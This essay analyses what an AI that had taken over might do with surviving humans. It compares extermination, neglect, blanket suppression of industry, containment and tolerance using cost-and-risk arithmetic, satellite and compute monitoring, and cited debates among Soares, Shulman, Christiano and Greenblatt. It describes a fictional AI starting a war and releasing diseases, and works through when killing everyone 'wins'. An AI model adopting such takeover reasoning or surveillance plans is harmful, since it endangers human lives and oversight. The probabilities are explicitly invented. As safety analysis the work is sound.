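An AI that wants people to survive may not mind how they live. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), an AI called U3 uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between the major powers and then releases engineered diseases. It outgrows the remaining human governments and confines the few survivors to managed environments. U3 doesn't have to forbid these people to build a power station, because it controls everything around them.

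An AI that cared only about human survival could suppress all industry, at least if the population were small. This would be harder if it wanted to keep billions of people alive, since about half the world depends on food grown with factory-made fertiliser. The AI would have to feed many of them itself or let them starve. Hoover saw the same problem with turning Germany into a pastoral state, and an AI that wanted everyone to survive would face it even if it cared about nothing else.

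An AI that cares about human comfort would have another reason not to suppress industry. In most societies before industry, nearly half of all children died before they grew up. The AI could supply medicine and heating itself, which would lead to something like U3's managed environments with better conditions. It could also let people make these things and forbid only what threatened it. Concern for comfort doesn't favor either option, so the AI would probably choose whichever took less effort.

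If an AI could provide for people perfectly well, only concern for their freedom would give it a reason to let them run their own industry. A commenter under Soares's post thought AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect other beings' boundaries, which is different from wanting to look after them. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would try not to interfere with existing ones.

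| What the AI cares about | What it might provide | Policy this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | A shelter, or villages that farm by hand | Blanket suppression, or any cheaper way to keep people alive |
| Comfort | Medicine, heating and plenty of food | Containment or tolerance, unless the AI supplies everything itself |
| Freedom | Room for people to decide how they live | Tolerance, or containment with few bans |

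In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov expects people to survive and live well within a small, fixed share of the universe's resources, but never to get more. He thinks a superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so no reason to mistreat people for profit, as farmers do with animals in factory farms. He therefore thinks people would be safer if they weren't useful to an AI, whereas Thompson hopes an AI will look after them because they are.

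Nesov's view depends on the AI caring slightly about people. He compares this to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't let die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no effort. Once an AI had decided to keep people, it could use its best technology to do it well, because only matter and computing power would be scarce. On this view, survivors might have far better technology than people have today, though they could never challenge the AI.

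One reader thought this balance was fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. Another reader worried that an impatient AI might use up the living world before it saved anyone. Nesov acknowledged in reply that a stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

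In the discussion with Soares, the researcher Carl Shulman made the most direct objection to blanket suppression. He wrote that confinement to the solar system or a low level of technology "can also be avoided at low cost". If an AI had the resources to watch everyone closely, it wouldn't need to keep them poor to be safe. Even a slight preference for people to be comfortable or free could then be enough for the AI to let them have industry.

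*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats all such outcomes as unlikely and most of them as catastrophic anyway. That may be right, but blanket suppression of industry requires an especially narrow kind of concern for people. The AI would have to care enough to keep them alive but hardly at all about how they live, or feel so threatened that its concern makes no difference. It might also have a peculiar idea of what is good for people and want them to farm by hand forever. It would then suppress their industry even if that industry posed no danger.

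## Comparing the five policies by cost and risk

An AI that let people live but didn't trust them would have to watch them for as long as it stayed in control, whereas an AI that killed everyone would have to act only once. The more effort the watching would take, the stronger this reason for extermination would be.

### Guards for every person

In his footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expected killing people to be much easier than watching them. In a reply that appears to be his, Carl Shulman argued that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own metabolism. The guards could also run the survivors' homes and equipment, and they would be copies of security systems the AI already used everywhere else.

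The claim about energy is believable for very good hardware. The human brain runs on 20 watts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, so five guards as efficient as a brain would use 100 watts, about the same as one human body. But crops that store 1% of the sunlight falling on them need 10,000 watts of it to supply a person with 100 watts of food. Solar panels on the same field would produce about 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for a hundred guards.

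Today's chips are much less efficient than brains. If eight billion people survived and the AI had 40 million H100-equivalents, it would have one chip for every 200 people. A large model needs a couple of dozen chips, although one set can handle many tasks at once. The AI would therefore have to watch most people lightly and focus on engineers and places with a lot of electricity.

The table shows what share of its energy an AI would need if it spent 100 watts on guarding each person.

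| AI's energy supply | Guarding 8 billion people | Guarding 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (what people use now) | 4% | 0.005% |
| 20,480 terawatts (ten doublings later) | 0.004% | 0.000005% |
| The sun's whole output | 2 parts in a quadrillion | 3 parts in a quintillion |

An AI whose energy doubled every year would go from the first row to the second in ten years. If it used 4% of its energy for guards instead of growth throughout that time, it would end up roughly five months behind. In practice the delay would be shorter, because the guards would take a smaller share of its energy each year.

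Soares also worried about how clever people are, and abundant energy doesn't remove that risk. Survivors might still find a software flaw that all the guards share. Shulman's reply works only if the AI's security is already impregnable. That may be true of an AI that has had decades to work on it, but it's a strong assumption for the first few years.

### What satellites can already see

An AI could spot a new chip plant in satellite photographs, without posting a guard in every house. The company Planet photographs nearly all the world's land every day, in enough detail to show objects about three metres across. A modern chip plant covers many football fields and takes years to build, so it would appear in hundreds of these photographs before it made any chips.

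Other satellites record light and heat. The VIIRS instrument on American weather satellites maps lights at night in blocks about 750 metres wide. The two newest Landsat satellites measure the heat of the ground in squares 100 metres wide, and together they pass over each place every eight days. Landsat 9, the newer one, cost about $750 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's yearly economic output.

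Heat would reveal a large computing site but not a small one. A thousand H100s release about a megawatt. Spread over one Landsat thermal pixel, this is 100 watts per square metre, which would probably stand out on a clear night. Sixteen H100s release about 20 kilowatts, or 2 watts per square metre, which ordinary differences between buildings could easily hide.

To find small sites, the AI would have to meter electricity, send inspectors or track the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this kind of work for nuclear material in most of the world's countries, and its inspections cost roughly $200 million a year, or about two millionths of world output.

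### What a ban on superintelligence would have to watch

MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, so its researchers have had to work out what enforcing such a ban would involve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also limit the size of training runs:

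- Above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could do as they liked.

*Article II* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect almost no households. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations and 29 years to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same source, acknowledges that these limits are only best guesses.

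The coalition would start by moving chips into monitored buildings. According to *Article V* of the same draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, this should be simple to verify for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. To find the rest, Scher and colleagues would use sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would also restrict research on better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

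Like MIRI, a controlling AI would want to stop people from building a superintelligence. MIRI's plan is a form of containment that leaves steelworks, hospitals and even today's AI services running, and Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They considered scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose a milder plan partly because governments would have to agree to it. An AI in control wouldn't need anyone's agreement, so it could choose the harsher version and still leave the rest of industry alone.

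Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan has weaknesses. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to one after two and a half years, and to the level of a home computer roughly one to two years after that. A single invention can also deliver about two years of this progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A completely different approach to AI might need hardly any chips.

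Survivors would probably progress much more slowly than this, because they would have few researchers and old machines. But dangerous models would already exist after an AI takeover, which is the situation the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would be more invasive. The limit of 16 chips is only just below the 18 that could hold Kimi K3, so an AI worried about stored models would want a lower limit, or would collect all the old chips.

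### The price of sparing people

To leave people alive, the AI would have to watch them and also keep them from dying as a side effect of its own growth. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates the resources this would take as a share of everything the AI could eventually have.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the price |
|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under one billionth |
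| People in a shelter on a ruined Earth | Less than preserving the Earth |
| People's minds, as software | About one trillionth, possibly less |

The main drawback for an AI of not wrecking the Earth is that it would expand a little more slowly at first. This would probably delay it by less than a month, and it would reach slightly less of the universe as a result. If it expected to go on expanding for a billion years, a month would be one part in 12 billion of that time. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He also thought a month's delay was about right, but added that on MIRI's view of how fast AI would advance, the delay should be more like hours or days. The people who most expect extinction should therefore expect the shortest delay from sparing the Earth.

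Energy matters less than delay. Yudkowsky points out that all the human bodies on Earth run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the sun's output. Letting sunlight through to the whole planet would take about 200,000 times that much power.

Keeping people as software takes the fewest resources, but many people wouldn't call it survival. Greenblatt counts it as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. People who existed only as programs on the AI's computers couldn't secretly build a chip plant, so the AI wouldn't need to guard against rebuilding.

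### A rule for choosing

To compare the policies, we can add up what each would take from the AI. Let *R* be the running cost of a policy, including any slower growth. Let *p* be the chance that survivors successfully challenge the AI under that policy, and *L* the share of its resources it would then lose. Let *V* be whatever value the AI gets from people, either because it cares about them or because it uses what they make. The best policy for the AI is the one with the lowest total:

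*R* + *p* × *L* − *V*.

This is the inequality *c* < *d* × *L* from the start, extended to more than two choices.

If the AI's total resources are 1, keeping the Earth habitable takes one billionth by Greenblatt's figure, although he thinks the true figure is probably lower. Monitoring takes one trillionth by Christiano's figure. If a successful rival AI would take half of everything, so that *L* is 0.5, monitoring is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a successful challenge by more than two in a trillion, because half of two trillionths is the one trillionth that monitoring takes.

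The other inputs are invented. Killing everyone takes one trillionth of the AI's resources and leaves no danger. Unmonitored survivors have a one-in-a-billion chance of successfully challenging the AI. Monitoring reduces that to one in 100 billion, whether the AI bans all industry or only advanced chips and certain weapons. The AI is secure and completely indifferent, so *V* is zero. Except for the chances, the figures in the table are in trillionths of the AI's resources.

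| Policy | Running cost | Chance of a successful challenge, per trillion | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extermination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blanket suppression | 1,001 | 10 | 5 | 1,006 |
| Containment | 1,001 | 10 | 5 | 1,006 |
| Neglect | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Tolerance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

Neglect has no running cost because a neglectful AI makes no effort to keep the Earth habitable. If its factories overheated the planet before survivors could build anything, the AI's expected loss would also fall to almost nothing. Neglect might then be better for the AI than extermination, though people would die under both policies.

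Extermination has the lowest total for this AI, as Soares expects, but hardly any of its advantage comes from saving on guards. Monitoring, which Soares and Shulman were arguing about, is one of the smallest numbers in the calculation. It takes one trillionth, while keeping Earth habitable takes a thousand trillionths. Even if Shulman's estimate for the guards were a hundred times too low, they would take only a tenth as much as keeping Earth habitable.

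### An AI that isn't yet secure

Humans would have a much larger chance of defeating the AI soon after a takeover. Suppose the chance were 2% if the AI left survivors alone, and 0.2% if it seized their chips and monitored them. Closing all industry might leave a slightly higher chance, say 0.3%, because billions of people would face starvation and have strong reason to fight. If the AI were confident that it could kill everyone, it might put its chance of being defeated in the attempt at 0.1%.

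With half of everything at stake, the expected loss is 0.05% for extermination, 0.1% for containment, 0.15% for blanket suppression and 1% for leaving people alone. The smallest gap between these losses is 500,000 times the resources needed to keep the Earth habitable. An insecure AI would therefore ignore the resources needed to run each policy and choose whichever it thought was safest, which with these numbers is extermination.

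But trying to kill everyone would be dangerous for a weak AI. If the attempt had a 0.5% chance of starting a war that the AI lost, containment would be the safest policy. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might gain by killing fewer people if it still wanted human allies during the transition. If the AI still depended on power stations run by humans, both extermination and a complete ban on industry would destroy it, so it would have to keep the factories open and put guards in them.

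An AI loses much more by sparing the Earth if it is competing with other AIs. If two AIs each double in size every year and one loses a month of growth, it ends up about 6% smaller, which could decide a war between otherwise equal AIs. That loss is about 60 million times Greenblatt's estimate of one billionth. His estimate is smaller because it covers AIs as a group, and they would have nearly the same universe to divide whichever of them won.

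### An impatient AI

An impatient AI would also lose more by sparing people, because Greenblatt's figure of one billionth applies only to an AI that hardly minds waiting. With an annual discount factor of *γ* = 0.99, postponing everything by a month loses about 0.08% of its value, over 800,000 times Greenblatt's figure. At *γ* = 0.8, the same delay loses nearly 2%.

An impatient AI would also care less about a distant threat. If survivors couldn't threaten it for fifty years, an AI with *γ* = 0.8 would discount the expected loss under neglect from 500 trillionths to less than a hundredth of one trillionth. Neglect would then have a lower total than extermination, which takes one trillionth of effort now. With *γ* = 0.9, the discounted loss would be about 2.6 trillionths, and extermination would again have the lower total. In both cases the AI would be too impatient to slow its growth for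 people's sake, so neglected survivors would live only until the factories made their land uninhabitable.

Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience would make an AI less likely to take over. Much of what it wanted could lose its value before the takeover was finished, and the AI would be more willing to accept a deal from humans instead.

### An AI with a reason to keep people

Now suppose a secure, patient AI cares slightly about people. It would give up 2,000 trillionths of its resources for them to live on a habitable Earth, and another 10 trillionths for them to have industry rather than farm by hand. Containment's total is then 1,006 − 2,010, or −1,004, compared with −994 for blanket suppression, −510 for tolerance and an unchanged 1 for extermination. Containment has the lowest total, but it beats blanket suppression only because of the 10 trillionths for industry, a tiny preference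 even for an AI that hardly cares about people.

If the AI would give up only 500 trillionths for people, none of the policies that preserve the Earth would be worthwhile. It might instead keep people in a shelter or store them as software, and it wouldn't have to forbid them anything.

Profit can have the same effect as concern. In the earlier tax example, based on Thompson's model, human output was worth 40 with all industry running, 38 without advanced chips and 10 from farming by hand. Scaled up in proportion, these become 4,000, 3,800 and 1,000 trillionths. The totals are then −2,794 for containment, −2,500 for tolerance and 6 for blanket suppression, where lower is better. Compared with tolerance, containment gives up 200 trillionths of output for 494 trillionths of extra safety, after subtracting the resources spent on guards. If the AI valued the forbidden products at more than 494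 trillionths, tolerating them would be better for it.

| Kind of AI | What changes from the first example | Best policy | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and indifferent | Nothing | Extermination | Neglect |
| Insecure, but confident it can kill everyone | Chances of defeat between 0.1% and 2% | Extermination | Containment |
| Insecure, and might lose a war of extermination | Trying to kill everyone has a 0.5% chance of defeat | Containment | Blanket suppression |
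| Impatient | *γ* = 0.8 and a threat fifty years away | Neglect | Extermination |
| Slightly concerned about people | 2,000 for people on a habitable Earth, 10 more for industry | Containment | Blanket suppression |
| Profiting from human output | Output worth 1,000 to 4,000, depending on the policy | Containment | Tolerance |

An AI that gets nothing from people has no reason to spend resources keeping the planet habitable, so it exterminates or neglects them. An AI with enough reason to keep people on Earth usually has some reason to let them have industry too, and a ban on chips and weapons removes most of the danger. Blanket suppression doesn't rank first in any row.

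### When blanket suppression would be the best policy

Blanket suppression can win if a narrow ban leaves noticeably more danger. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a successful challenge under containment and *p*₂ the chance under blanket suppression. Let *q* be the extra value the AI gets when people have industry. If monitoring takes the same effort in both cases, blanket suppression is better when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* > *q*.

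For the slightly concerned AI, *q* is 10 trillionths and *L* is 0.5, so the difference in chances has to exceed 20 in a trillion. Suppose people could hide chip-making inside ordinary industry, and this raised the chance under containment from 10 in a trillion to 100. Containment's total would rise from −1,004 to −959, and blanket suppression would win with a lower total of −994.

The AI could also watch more closely. If six times as much monitoring brought the chance back to 10 in a trillion, containment's total would be −999, and containment would again be the better policy. Blanket suppression is therefore better only if extra monitoring can't remove the danger or takes more resources than the AI would gain from people's industry.

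Whether people could hide a chip plant in a dairy depends on what kind of chips they wanted to make. In 2021 an American hobbyist named Sam Zeloof made a chip with 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, while an H100 has 80 billion. A plant that makes advanced chips can use 100 megawatts of electricity, as well as very pure chemicals and extremely precise machines. An AI that ran the electricity grid would notice a dairy using as much power as a small city. Two dozen salvaged chips would be much easier to hide, since they would fit in a barn and need only about 30 kilowatts.

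The one advantage of a total ban is that it's easy to check from a distance. If nobody may have electricity, any bright light at night is a violation, and the AI doesn't have to decide what the light is for. Under a narrow ban, it would have to look inside buildings. But someone running old chips in a barn could cover the windows, so the AI would still have to search under a total ban. Easy checking would matter most to an AI that was short of guards, but such an AI would often be short of robots too and need the electricity grid to keep running.

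The AI could also keep people alive in ways that require it to give up less than blanket suppression does, such as a shelter. It would prefer blanket suppression only if it would give up about a thousand trillionths to have people living on the open Earth, but cared less about their industry than about avoiding a small extra risk.

### Mistakes in comparing the policies

Comparing blanket suppression only with tolerance can make suppression look more useful than it is. In the first example, its total is 494 trillionths lower than tolerance's, but containment's total is lower by exactly the same amount. The argument for stopping survivors from building a rival AI is usually an argument for watching them, which both suppression and containment include. Anyone defending a ban on refrigerators has to show what it would add once the AI had dealt with the chips.

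An AI may not choose a policy just because it takes few resources. Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent AI gets nothing for giving up even a billionth of its resources. Even an AI that did care might not act on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations almost never manage to carry out extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, however little they require, because somebody has to take the trouble. He thinks an AI that was already running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this. Likewise, killing everyone may take little effort for an AI that controls the planet, but it could still miss some people.

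The numbers themselves are also unreliable. Nobody has measured a superintelligence's resources, Christiano's guess about what an AI would gain by killing people spans a factor of a thousand, and the probabilities in the tables are made up. Some of the results don't depend much on the exact numbers, though. If preserving the Earth took a trillionth of the AI's resources instead of a billionth, containment would come to 7 trillionths for the indifferent AI and extermination would still come to 1. The comparison between containment and blanket suppression wouldn't change, because both preserve the Earth.

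The tiny chances are the least reliable inputs. An AI might calculate that survivors had a one-in-100-billion chance of defeating it, but the chance that it had made a mistake in the calculation would surely be higher. If it allowed a one-in-a-million chance that its security had a flaw people could exploit, the expected loss from leaving anyone alive would be 500,000 trillionths. That is far more than the slightly concerned AI would give up for people, so it would kill them. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for people would still spare them, because a thousandth is a billion trillionths. Greenblatt gives about a 30% chance that an AI would care at least that much, or have some outside reason to act as if it did.

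The same doubt can also favour blanket suppression. If closing ordinary industry removed a tenth of that one-in-a-million chance, the AI would gain 50,000 trillionths. An AI that valued people's survival highly but their industry at less than 50,000 trillionths would then have a reason to close the factories. But it would have to believe that people could exploit the flaw if they had a working steelworks, and couldn't if they had only an old laptop in a barn.
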